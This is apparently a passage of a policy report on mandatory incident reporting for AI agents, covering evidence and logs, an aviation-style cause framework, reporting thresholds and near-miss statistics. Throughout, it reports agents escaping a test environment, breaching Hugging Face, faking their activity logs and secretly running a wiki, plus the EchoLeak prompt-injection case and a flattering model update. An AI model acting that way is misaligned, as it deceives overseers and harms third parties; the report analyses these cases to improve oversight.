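Suppose an accounting firm gives an AI agent access to its email and bank account so that the agent can pay suppliers, and $90,000 goes to a stranger. The bank statement would look the same in each of four possible cases. An employee may have ordered the payment (misuse by a user), or an outsider may have hidden an instruction in an invoice that the agent read (misuse by a third party). The agent may have chosen the wrong account on its own (an autonomous action), or it may have given the wrong account number to an employee, who then made the transfer (an unsafe output).

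### What an investigator needs

| Record | What it could show about the payment |
|---|---|
| User's prompts | An employee's order to pay the stranger |
| Emails, files and web pages the agent read | An instruction that an outsider had hidden |
| System instructions, which the developer or deployer sets in advance | A rule such as "pay every invoice under $100,000" |
| The model's reasoning and outputs | The step at which the wrong account number appeared |
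| Tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software | Whether the agent or the employee made the transfer |
| Permissions | Whether the agent could pay new accounts, and who allowed it |
| Model version and change log | A recent update that may have introduced the fault |
| Safeguard records | A warning that nobody read, or a filter that someone had switched off |

With all of these, an investigator could usually work out who or what started the payment. Intent would still be hard to establish, because an employee who ordered the payment might have been stealing or have believed a fake invoice. The investigator would also want to know who allowed the agent to pay without a second signature. Sidhu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping records of approvals, oversight and design changes as well as technical logs.

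The records can also mislead. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs during the Hugging Face breach. A vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia told Axios, in *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), that the "harness", the software through which an agent acts, can serve as its flight recorder. For that to work, the agent must be unable to edit the harness's records.

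### A framework for agent incidents

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan adapt a method from aviation and other dangerous industries, which treats an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They look for three types of cause:

- **System factors** are choices made in building the agent. They include its training data and feedback, its training methods, its system instructions and its "scaffolding", the code that connects the model to users and tools. These stay the same from one use to the next, so a single fault can produce a whole class of incidents.
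- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use. The task may be unclear, a tool may fail or give the agent more access than it needs, or the information the agent reads may be missing, false or malicious.
- **Cognitive errors** are the visible mistakes closest to the harm. An agent can overlook something, misunderstand it, make a bad decision or carry out a good one incorrectly. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume that agents think as people do.

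They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The system factor was scaffolding that neither filtered the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output. The contextual factor was an attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain because public information wasn't enough to tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden command for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway.

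EchoLeak has causes of all three types, so a company using the framework can't give it a single label such as "misuse". But the framework can help the company identify which facts it can report early. The logs should show who sent each instruction, which is a contextual fact, so a company can often find it within days.

System factors can take much longer to identify. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. A duty to report shouldn't depend on identifying such a cause first.

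### Who lacks which evidence

Victims usually have the least evidence. The pharmacy customer could save her conversation, but she couldn't see the chatbot's system instructions, the model version or the safeguard records. A deployer such as the accounting firm knows what permissions it gave the agent, but not how the developer trained the model or what changed in the last update.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can have most of the remaining information, unless it has agreed not to keep it. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they store no prompts or outputs by default. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* says that a thorough investigation may be impossible in such cases, but suggests that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse by those customers.

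The developer of a downloadable model has the training records but normally no logs of how people use it. Any logs are on the computer of whoever ran the model, and a criminal can delete them. Better record-keeping by developers would do little to make up for these missing logs.

A company attacked by an unknown agent has the opposite problem. It can record the attack in detail but can't see the agent's instructions, which is why Hugging Face couldn't tell whether a person had sent the agents. Outsiders can sometimes learn more. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers rebuilt deleted pages of the German wiki from its edit history. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) adds that visits from OpenAI's internet addresses just before the posting stopped were evidence that the company knew. Such traces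 can show what agents wrote and who probably ran them, but not what the agents had been told to do, unless the agents repeated their instructions.

In public databases, causes have to be judged on even less evidence. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) attributes lost files to the model's "malfunction and misalignment in interpreting user instructions and permissions". That explanation is AI-generated and based on a news article. It may be right, but only the prompts and permissions could show whether a user had unintentionally authorised the deletions.

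### What the 38.3% figure shows

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI cloud services. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%, and automated monitors caught the rest.

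Most of these incidents probably weren't harms that AI laws cover. Among the severe incidents the researchers studied closely, 49.8% involved slow or unavailable services, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output, including bad answers and faulty content filters. The researchers note that users often report invalid output, but they don't give a separate percentage for it, so the 38.3% figure doesn't estimate how many unsafe outputs monitors miss.

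The figure may overstate the problem because nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and their monitoring was immature. It may also understate the problem, since the records include only detected incidents. The data come from one company and end in early 2024. "People" includes Microsoft's engineers as well as customers.

The study suggests that a large company needed people to tell it about many faults in its own services. It also shows that a fault can be hard to diagnose even after someone notices it. Strange output could come from a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a software bug or a customer's misuse. Chen and colleagues don't try to separate harmful misuse from unsafe outputs, so the study can't show which of the two is easier for monitors to detect.

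### Who gains from calling it misuse?

The company that decides whether an incident is reportable usually holds the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, includes detection, triage, investigation and external reporting in the company's own response to critical safety incidents. This is efficient because nobody else can read the logs as quickly, but outsiders may never see the evidence for a decision not to report.

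If a law exempts misuse, a company gains by blaming the user, as OpenAI's defence in the Adam Raine case suggests. The accounting firm's agent may have had a serious flaw, yet its developer could truthfully report that an outsider planted the malicious invoice, without mentioning that the filter should have caught it.

Other labels can be just as convenient. A developer could describe a cyberattack as supervised by a human, which would keep it outside the American state laws' list of catastrophic conduct. In the wiki case, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the episode an instance of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. The case shows that being honest about the cause doesn't guarantee disclosure. It doesn't prove that OpenAI chose the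 label to avoid a duty, because the label may well have been accurate and the company did eventually report the episode to the EU.

A company can also avoid learning what it would have to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do risk assessments badly, or skip them, if a duty to report arises only from an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it. They add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

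On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. This is more than the law clearly required, but the company still chooses what to publish.

A better way to weaken the incentive is to require a report whatever the cause. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, has drafted a scheme that would do this for cyber incidents involving AI agents, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report whenever an AI system accessed or exploited a third party's system without authorisation. According to the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," and a member that believed its agent was in a simulation would still have to report. Then nobody would gain by calling the Hugging Face breach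 misuse or an accident. But SAFE deals with security, so it wouldn't cover the case of the pharmacy customer.

### Reporting before the cause is known

SAFE's draft also lets members report in stages. Axios gives most of the timetable, and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, adds the 72-hour limit.

| Time limit | What a SAFE member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
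| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send the exchange a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

The Hugging Face breach shows why reporting in stages helps. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and could have reported almost at once that no person had ordered the attack and that the usual hacking filters were off. The best public evidence that the agents had tried to mislead anyone appeared 37 days later, in METR and Redwood's investigation, though OpenAI may have found it sooner in its own logs. But California's law makes the duty to report depend on deception and allows only 15 days after discovery, so a developer might have to decide whether to do so before it has the evidence.

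Staged reports work best if the duty begins when a company reasonably suspects that its model contributed to a listed harm. New York's law and the EU's rule on deaths already use similar tests. The drawback is more false alarms. In the Microsoft study, 11.0% of the generative-AI incidents raised by monitors were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those reported by people. If every automated alert triggered the duty, companies would pass those false alarms to the authority, so they should have a day or two to check first.

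Early reports can also be wrong or take engineers away from stopping the harm. When a quick report would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice, with details after the event. The notice may also reach the wrong office, since nobody can be sure at first whether an attacker was involved. The OECD therefore sees a need for clear ways to pass a case from safety officials to security officials. Companies will be more willing to send an uncertain report if the law lets them correct it without a penalty.

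### Keeping logs and identifying agents

Later reports depend on which records survive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation begins or if the agent does riskier work, such as making purchases. As of 2025, Anthropic stored prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, but it could keep those that broke its rules for up to two years. OpenAI took 54 days to detect its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, so a 30-day limit would have erased the logs of the breach before OpenAI detected it.

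If only rule-breaking conversations are kept longer, a poisoner's suspicious conversation might remain on file for two years, while a polite but wrong answer to a patient is deleted after a month. An investigator looking back a year later would then find more evidence of misuse than of unsafe outputs, even if unsafe outputs had been more common.

Keeping everything for two years would fix this but seriously compromise privacy, because the logs would include millions of people's medical and personal conversations. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that researchers have re-identified people in supposedly anonymous data. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the model version, permissions and safeguard records for a long time, but the conversations only briefly unless someone reports harm. Reports could then include redacted extracts, and only investigators could see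 the full logs.

GovAI recommends that laws specify which data frontier developers must preserve. It also recommends that laws require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it. An agent could, for example, carry a digital identifier that a website can record and a developer can look up. Identifiers would help most when an ordinary agent makes a mistake. A criminal would remove the identifier, and an agent that has escaped a test might not use it. Identifiers could also let websites track what people do through their agents, unless only the developer can link an identifier to a user.

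A less burdensome rule would require large developers to search their records when a victim sends them technical details of an attack. Hugging Face could have sent such a request to several developers without knowing which one was responsible. The law would need to limit these requests to genuine incidents, or companies could use them to get information about rivals' customers.

### Safe harbours, investigators and whistleblowers

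A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets set conditions. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes one for liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours in a pilot, which seems wise because little is known about how they affect AI companies.

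SAFE offers no formal legal protection. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but companies that welcome a draft may behave differently when they have an embarrassing incident to report.

A safe harbour that is too broad would harm victims. If reporting the $90,000 payment protected the agent's developer from being sued over it, the accounting firm would lose both its money and its claim. Protecting only the report would be fairer, because a claimant couldn't use it as an admission but could still sue using the underlying logs. A company that hid or destroyed evidence should lose the protection.

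Safe harbours encourage companies to be candid, but they don't show whether a company's account is complete. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The questions Arnold and Llerena raise about Hugging Face give an idea of what investigators would ask:

- How hard was the test environment to escape?
- Did the prompts and incentives push the models towards this behaviour?
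- Had OpenAI seen similar incidents before?
- How long did detection take, and did the company's own monitoring work?

The investigators would also need to choose the scope themselves. METR and Redwood had agreed to limits on what they would examine, and Mowshowitz says that OpenAI left the wiki episode out of their potential investigation. METR and Redwood couldn't have asked about the episode because they didn't know it had happened.

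Independent investigations also have drawbacks. Investigators may need to rerun the same model version with the same tools, sometimes on the company's premises, which exposes trade secrets and users' data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* says regulators may not always have the technical expertise. These investigations will take weeks or months, so they can correct a first report but not replace it, and an authority could carry out only a few each year.

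None of this helps if the company never discloses the incident. After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one member says the company refused to answer. According to Nolan, unnamed employees later told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but that doesn't fully answer the allegation about executives.

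Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI is introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Managers could learn of problems sooner, but the process won't help when they want to keep a problem quiet. Employees also need a confidential way to reach an authority, and protection from dismissal even if the event turns out not to be reportable, since they will seldom know enough to judge. They might disclose private conversations or trade secrets, or misread an incident they saw only part of, but these risks would be smaller if they reported to trained officials than if they leaked to the press. A confidential channel would do little about a criminal working alone with a downloaded model, who has no colleagues to report the misuse.

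## Where should the reporting threshold be set?

Good logs and independent investigators are of little use if the law never requires a report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no breakout by an AI model has yet clearly met the reporting threshold in American state laws, so companies choose what to disclose and when. Google, for example, took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked for comment.

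Proposals for a better threshold differ in what a company would have to report: harm above a fixed level, any harm, both harm and near misses, or events that reveal something new about what models can do or how safeguards fail.

### Who wants which design

Most of the American state laws rely on a fixed level of harm, and a new California bill would keep that design but lower the level. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 in December 2026, arguing that models had advanced faster than legislators expected. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), the bill would cut the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also make companies disclose loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. The lower threshold would have less effect than it appears to if the bill keeps the present list of conduct,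 which doesn't include bad medical advice.

The EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents, not of all "incidents", as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance. A law could instead require reports of any harm by adopting the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which has no severity threshold. That would end arguments about how serious an injury was, but none of the main proposals relies on that definition alone.

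In *AI Incidents*, a paper for the research centre CSET, Dixon and Frase (2025) use the OECD's broad definition of harm and would also require reports of near misses, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign at an empty junction. A near miss differs from an accident only in its outcome, so it can warn of a new danger. It can also show what prevented the harm, which engineers can then strengthen. Dixon and Frase would leave hazards, where nothing has happened yet, to voluntary reporting.

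GovAI's September 2026 brief also recommends making near-miss reports mandatory and applying the reporting duty to models during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main evidence is the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an evaluation. GovAI also proposes that developers plan how to fix the failures they report, and that someone check that they fixed them.

Arnold and Llerena would decide which events to report by how much each is likely to change what the government or the public believes about risk. Good candidates are unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Stolen model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody had been harmed. They argue that if a law covered only disasters, the government would learn little from the reports that it wouldn't learn from the news.

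In August 2026 OpenAI asked California for a much narrower version of this. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked that SB 53 require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise the outsider's confidential information. The word "could" suggests that failed attempts would count. The definition leaves out help with weapons and harmful advice. It probably also leaves out Anthropic's visa applications, since that model used a public form and apparently bypassed no security controls.

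OpenAI's definition closely fits an incident that OpenAI had already disclosed, so adopting it would place little extra burden on the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports a more cynical view, that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for restraining them. Even so, OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring as well as reporting (Fortune, 2026), because a company can't report incidents it hasn't noticed. The other proposals mostly lack a monitoring requirement.

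### Smaller and downloadable models

None of these designs helps if the law doesn't cover the company. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that "adapts its strategy as it spreads from one device to the next". Laws that cover only the models trained with the most computation may never apply to the models behind such a worm.

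Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how autonomous a system is, where people use it and which tools it can operate. They would also have companies across the supply chain share the duty to report, because the developer of a downloadable model can't see what happens to it, but a hosting company or the business that runs the agent may be able to. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wants the law to cover more companies.

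The case for wider coverage is good, but a ten-person firm can't run an incident office like OpenAI's. Matias and Zhang suggest infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. A legislature could also ask less of small firms, perhaps a one-page form after a death or serious injury. These measures would still miss a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home, since no hosting company or employer would have anything to report.

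### The case for a high threshold

The Frontier Model Forum makes the most familiar argument for a high threshold, which is that trivial reports would hide the serious ones. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots responded harmfully in about 4 million conversations with Americans about suicide or self-harm in 2025. If each counted as a near miss that had to be reported, an authority would receive about 11,000 reports a day on that subject alone.

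The authority also needs to be able to act on the reports it reads. The Forum adds that a duty to report doesn't create this ability, which requires staff and procedures that grow with the number of reports. An office that receives thousands of reports and acts on ten may be worse than one that receives twenty, because companies and the public will assume that somebody is dealing with the rest.

Reporting also takes staff time. If a developer has 30 near misses a year and must spend 200 hours investigating each one, that comes to 6,000 hours. This is more than three people's full-time work, and some of them would otherwise be fixing the faults.

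Reports also need to be kept confidential, because a useful one may describe a working jailbreak or a weakness that nobody has repaired. Wei and Heim observe that sharing information about security flaws, and perhaps about misuse, carries risks, whereas sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes New York's exemption of reports from public-records requests. The exemption keeps reports from competitors and journalists but does not protect them from hackers, and a lower threshold would make the office that holds them a more attractive target by increasing their number.

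The hardest objection to answer is that requiring companies to report every near miss they find discourages them from looking, because the company that searches most thoroughly files the most reports and appears the most dangerous. The Forum warns of a similar effect on voluntary sharing. A developer that would otherwise tell its competitors about a new jailbreak may keep quiet if telling them creates a duty to tell the government.

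Finally, the Forum argues that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, which makes their reports impossible to compare. Such vagueness is a problem for Arnold and Llerena's design. If a company decides for itself what was "unexpected", it can avoid a report by saying that it had expected the event. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider can instead avoid a report by saying that a use was unexpected.

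These are good arguments, but several of them support a precise threshold more than a high one. For example, "any theft of model weights" is a very precise definition that requires no harm and would produce few reports. The argument about incentives does favour a high threshold, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for monitoring, as OpenAI suggests. Companies would then have to search for incidents, though they could still do it badly.

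### How soon would a regulator notice a change?

Near misses are useful partly because they are more common than serious harms. Suppose a regulator sees an average of one serious harm and 30 near misses a year, and both rates then double. The ratio of 30 to 1 is an assumption, but it is cautious compared with the highest estimate Wei and Heim cite, 300 to 1. Suppose also that the regulator knows the old rates, companies report everything, and events occur independently.

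The regulator needs a rule for telling a real change from bad luck. Let r be the old yearly rate and N the number of events in the t years since the change. The regulator raises the alarm if N reaches a number c that the old rate would produce no more than 5% of the time. It wants at least an 80% chance of catching a true doubling. With N following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, the two conditions are:

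P(N ≥ c, if the mean is rt) ≤ 0.05

P(N ≥ c, if the mean is 2rt) ≥ 0.80

The shortest period that meets both conditions is the time in which the regulator would expect about 9.1 events at the old rate (rt). The regulator must wait that long and raise the alarm if it has seen 15 or more events (c).

| | Serious harms | Near misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old yearly rate | 1 | 30 |
| New yearly rate | 2 | 60 |
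| Chance of noticing after one year | 14% | over 99% |
| Wait for an 80% chance of noticing | about 9 years | under 4 months |

Nine years is too long to be useful, because nobody will still be using the models concerned. Near misses keep their advantage even if companies fail to report many of them. If companies report only a third, the regulator receives ten reports a year instead of 30 and waits about 11 months.

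The assumption that events are independent matters more for AI than for most products, because one fault can affect every copy of a model. If the 30 near misses come from six faults that each cause five, the regulator has only six independent events a year to judge by and would need about a year and a half.

### When near misses mislead

A rise in reported near misses can have a harmless cause. If a company installs better monitoring and detects 60% of its near misses instead of 30%, its reports double although nothing has become more dangerous. To the regulator, this looks the same as the doubling in the example. Heavier use of a model also increases reports, but it usually puts more people at risk too.

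The number of near misses can also fall while the danger rises. A clerk who checks an AI agent's payments might catch 30 of the 31 wrong ones each year. If the company dismissed the clerk, it would record no near misses and 31 losses. A regulator that tracked only near misses would think the company had improved.

Common near misses also don't necessarily reveal much about rare disasters. Suppose 29 of the 30 near misses involve agents that open the wrong website and one involves help with a weapon. If the danger from weapons doubles, the total rises only from 30 to 31, and no statistical rule will detect that. The regulator would do better to count each kind of event separately and ask how each company found its cases and how many people used the model.

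Counting near misses may not help at all with the gravest dangers, because there may be only one warning. The escape that an OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 mattered because it showed what the agents could do. Arnold and Llerena's design suits such warnings better than a tally does.

### Tiers, summaries and a list that can change

A tiered law would treat grave and minor events differently. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a typical proposal, in which companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but could choose whether to report near misses. This would address most of the concern about too many reports. Its weakness is that few companies may take part in the voluntary tier, as happened on American railways.

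Wei and Heim find a consensus in the literature that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses, but say that reporting could still be compulsory. Arnold and Llerena would require brief reports for a wide range of events and more detailed ones for a few. If a brief report took four hours to prepare, the 30 near misses in the earlier example would take 120 hours a year to report instead of 6,000.

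Short early notices also seem workable. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Australian Medicare breach to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A law would need to say where the notice goes as well as when it is due.

Periodic summaries would reduce the burden further. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company doesn't suffer for looking for problems. For chatbots, a summary is probably the only practical way to cover millions of bad answers. But a company could hide one alarming event in a total, and if reports are anonymous, the regulator can't ask the company about the problem.

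The timing of summaries also matters. If OpenAI had been required to send California a monthly summary of escapes from test environments, due two weeks after each month ended, the state would have heard about the May event in mid-June, almost four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. A quarterly summary due 30 days after the quarter ended would have arrived on 30 July, when the breach was already public. Monthly reporting would have helped only if the team that saw the event had recognised that it belonged in the summary and somebody at the state office had read the summary.

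Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to have the power to revise the list of reportable events, because an event that is worth reporting when it is new may be hardly worth it once everyone understands it. Legislatures are slow to make such revisions. OpenAI published its request in the final days of California's 2026 session, and lawmakers can't take up Bauer-Kahan's bill until January 2027. A regulator might have added escapes from test environments to the list within weeks of the July breach.

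An opinion article in Independent Australia proposes that existing regulators set the thresholds for their own fields, while Australia's AI Safety Institute keeps a register of near misses. A medical regulator probably knows better than an AI office which dosing errors are dangerous, but a general-purpose model could then face a different threshold in each field.

A regulator that can revise the list can also shorten it, and companies would lobby for that. California's office took a narrow view of SB 53 in August. A sensible limit would be a statutory minimum that the regulator could add to but not reduce, covering at least deaths, serious injuries and stolen model weights. Even with that limit, early decisions may be hard to undo. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California first sorts its incident information to shape how the state manages AI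 risk for years.

### Six cases under six rules

The six standard cases show how far these rules differ. Whether each case is reportable depends on its facts, so the table assumes the following:

- In the weapons case, police arrest the user before anyone comes to harm.
- The distressed user spends a week in hospital after self-harm.
- The agent that obeys hidden instructions sends a company's confidential business files to the attacker.
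- The agent that attacks without instructions copies another company's internal data but doesn't deceive its developer.
- The person who strips a downloadable model's safeguards uses it to seriously injure one victim.
- The fraud victim loses $40,000.

In the table, every model is on the market and large enough to be covered by both the EU and California rules, and every developer knows what happened. The table's threshold for the fixed-level design is one death or serious injury, or $1 million in damage, from any kind of conduct by the model.

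| Case | EU rule for systemic-risk models | California | Fixed level | Any harm | Harm and near misses | New capability or failed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Probably | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Hidden instructions | Uncertain | No | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Agent's own attack | Uncertain | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
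| Stripped safeguards | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Fraud | Uncertain | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the self-harm case, the answers other than California's assume the company accepts that its model contributed, which it may well deny.

The EU column is mostly uncertain because these cases don't fit the Act's four harms well. The agent's own attack and the hidden instructions raise the same doubt as the Hugging Face breach, and Fischer and Presta point out that the Commission's guidance on cybersecurity breaches isn't binding. In the fraud case, it is unclear whether lost savings count as harm to property and whether a well-written letter counts as an incident. The developer of the stripped model could argue that it is no longer responsible for a version someone else altered.

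California's one uncertain result arises because its law makes unauthorised changes to a model's weights reportable if they lead to an injury, and stripping out safeguards usually changes the weights. The developer might therefore have to report a single injury if the model's licence forbids removing safeguards, but apparently not if the licence allows any change. Legislators were probably thinking of intruders in a company's own systems, so a court might reject this reading of the law, whatever the licence says.

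A threshold set at a fixed level of harm catches the two cases in which somebody is badly hurt, but misses the weapons case, the most dangerous of the six. A threshold of any harm misses it too. Adding near misses makes all six cases reportable, including the fraud, and therefore every similar fraud as well. The design based on new capabilities and failed safeguards comes closest to picking out the cases an AI authority could learn from. It works least well for the model whose safeguards were removed. It is already well known that people can do this, so the authority would learn something new only if the model proved unexpectedly useful to the attacker.

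A law could close that gap by combining this design with a duty to report deaths and serious injuries. Five of the six cases would then be reportable or probably reportable, and ordinary fraud would not be unless someone was seriously hurt.

### Should misuse be part of the trigger?

Four of the six cases involve misuse: the weapons help, the hidden instructions, the stripped safeguards and the fraud. Exempting misuse would remove all four from the "harm and near misses" column, so the authority would avoid reports of scam letters but also miss the weapons case and the hidden instructions. The exemption would achieve even less in the column for new capabilities and failed safeguards, which already excludes ordinary fraud. A law can instead exclude scam letters by making reporting depend on whether a safeguard failed, with the remaining cases collected as yearly totals.

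A rule that covered only misuse would be no better. It would leave out the distressed user and the agent that attacked on its own, and Hugging Face's first report would have depended on a fact that only OpenAI could establish.

A near-miss rule can still depend indirectly on the user's intent. If a terrorist got weapons help from a model and police prevented the attack, the event was a near miss. If a curious student got the same answer, arguably no attack was ever close. The company would have received the same prompts in both cases and might never learn which kind of user it had. A rule based on failed safeguards avoids this problem because the safeguard failed whoever the user was.

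The report is therefore the better place to record misuse. Dixon and Frase include it there under "mechanism of harm". They list technical factors, such as a system failure, separately from other factors, such as careless use or deliberate abuse, and a company can fill in both. They also accept that some of this information will emerge only after further investigation, so a company could leave the cause blank in its first notice.

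The cause should still affect how a report is handled after it arrives. Fewer people should read a description of a working jailbreak than a description of a wrong dose. Wei and Heim point to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through a single contact point and passes each one to the right agency. An AI authority could do the same, sending the weapons case to security officials and the self-harm case to health officials, even though both companies filled in the same form.
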